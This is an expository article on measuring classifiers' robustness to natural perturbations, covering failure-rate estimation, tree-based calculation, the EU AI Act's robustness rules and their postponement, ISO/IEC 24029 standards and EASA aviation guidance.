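Evenly distributed pixel noise is convenient for experiments, but no camera produces exactly that. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) use a probability distribution to describe the errors that might really affect an input, such as sensor noise or mistakes in data processing. The distribution can differ from one input to the next. They then estimate how likely these errors are to change the classifier's prediction. One of their examples is a classifier that predicts fog at an airport.

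The distance to the nearest failure is a poor guide to the probability that measurement error will cause one. Suppose a fog classifier uses a temperature reading with a standard error of 0.1 degrees and a humidity reading with a standard error of 2 points. One forecast would change if the temperature were 0.5 degrees higher, and another if the humidity were 2 points higher. The first forecast's failure is nearer in raw units, but it is five standard errors away, so the chance of a change is about 3 in 10 million. The second's is one standard error away, so the chance is 16%.

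The method checks only whether the prediction changes, not whether it was right. Scher and Trügler argue that this is useful when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, an insurer whose model rejects a customer might want to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision, and to send cases where it would not to a human.

They consider their method suitable only for classifiers with few inputs because it relies on sampling. This is too pessimistic about sampling, since the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the rate and the number of samples, not on the number of inputs. For images, describing the disturbance is the harder problem. A temperature sensor has a stated error, but nobody has a comparable distribution for dirt on a lens.

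For classifiers built from decision trees, testers can calculate the probability without sampling. A tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, which divides the input space into boxes with one label each. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, add up the probabilities that the disturbed input lands in each box with the original label. But the number of boxes grows quickly, and ten inputs with nine thresholds each produce 10 billion. Ignoring boxes outside the region that contains 99% of the noise makes the calculation much faster and changes the answer by at most one percentage point. Deep networks don't divide the input space into such simple boxes, so testers still have to sample.

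### Chance or an opponent

The best argument for measuring failure rates is that many deployed classifiers encounter harmful inputs by chance more often than from an attacker. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network is unlikely to be perfectly robust, and even if it were, a verifier probably couldn't prove it. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough. Knowing only that a failure exists doesn't help much, but the manufacturer can compare a failure rate with an acceptable level of risk.

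But the estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the assumed distribution. Suppose a classifier fails when a normally distributed disturbance exceeds six standard deviations, which happens about one time in a billion. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the tester assumed, the threshold is only five true standard deviations away, and failures are almost 300 times as common. More samples can't correct this error, because they come from the same wrong distribution.

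Leaving a condition out of the test entirely is worse. If one image in a thousand shows low sun on a wet road, and the classifier always fails on such images, its failure rate is at least one in a thousand. A test that adds pixel noise to dry-road images could still give an estimate of one in a billion. Testing with any amount of pixel noise would also not have revealed the viewpoint failures that ViewFool found.

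An opponent escapes the estimate altogether, because an opponent doesn't draw perturbations at random. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more in that case. A developer who expects both accidents and attacks therefore needs both measurements, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. (Randomized smoothing does turn a failure rate under noise into a worst-case guarantee, but only for the majority vote over noisy copies.)

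### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so robustness is a separate requirement from accuracy. The article also separates accidental faults from deliberate attacks. It describes robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and it puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, in a list of attacks that providers must address where appropriate.

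Article 15 of the EU AI Act directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't specify a test or set a threshold. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. Neither article mentions a perturbation radius or a search budget.

These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for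 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, publish a series of voluntary documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full standard on formal methods. It covers solvers, abstract interpretation (the family that includes interval bounds), reachability analysis and model checking. These methods can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

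ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, which covers statistical methods, in December 2025. By June 2026 voting had closed, but ISO/IEC still listed the draft as under development. The draft defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, and explicitly separates assessing robustness from analysing performance. Its definition of stability, the ability to give the same output under specified perturbations, is closer to local robustness.

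Much of what the draft calls robustness is broader than a classifier's behaviour near one input. For a German speech recogniser, it includes handling background noise, rare words and Austrian German. It also includes handling a shift in speakers, such as when a system designed for equal numbers of men and women ends up with 80% men. A developer could study these cases by measuring accuracy on suitable recordings, without searching the neighbourhood of any input.

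The draft lists several kinds of measurement, including the drop in performance under a perturbation, the curvature of the network's function, and statistical reliability engineering, which estimates the rates of rare failures. It requires developers to define and justify the thresholds themselves. They must also test perturbations separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. During operation, they must repeat the assessment with newly collected data, more often for high-risk applications.

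This procedure is sensible, but two developers could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same network if one chose a mild disturbance and a lenient threshold and the other chose a severe disturbance and a strict threshold. A reviewer would have to examine the written justification for these choices.

### Aviation

The AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but the 2026 amendment requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 15, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to prepare those rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover systems that assist people and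 systems that work with them as a team. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

EASA treats robustness as a separate problem. In a 2021 presentation, NASA listed the challenges behind EASA's first AI guidelines and separated the lack of robustness guarantees from problems with data and with model bias and variance. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also names technical robustness as one element of the new framework.

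The method EASA names, learning assurance, is a documented development process rather than a particular robustness test. It extends aviation's usual V-shaped sequence of design and verification into a W-shaped one by adding steps for managing data and training the network. The agency's summary of the 2025 proposal gives no numerical threshold for robustness. According to Halldale, the amount of assurance depends on how much authority the AI system has and how serious a failure would be.
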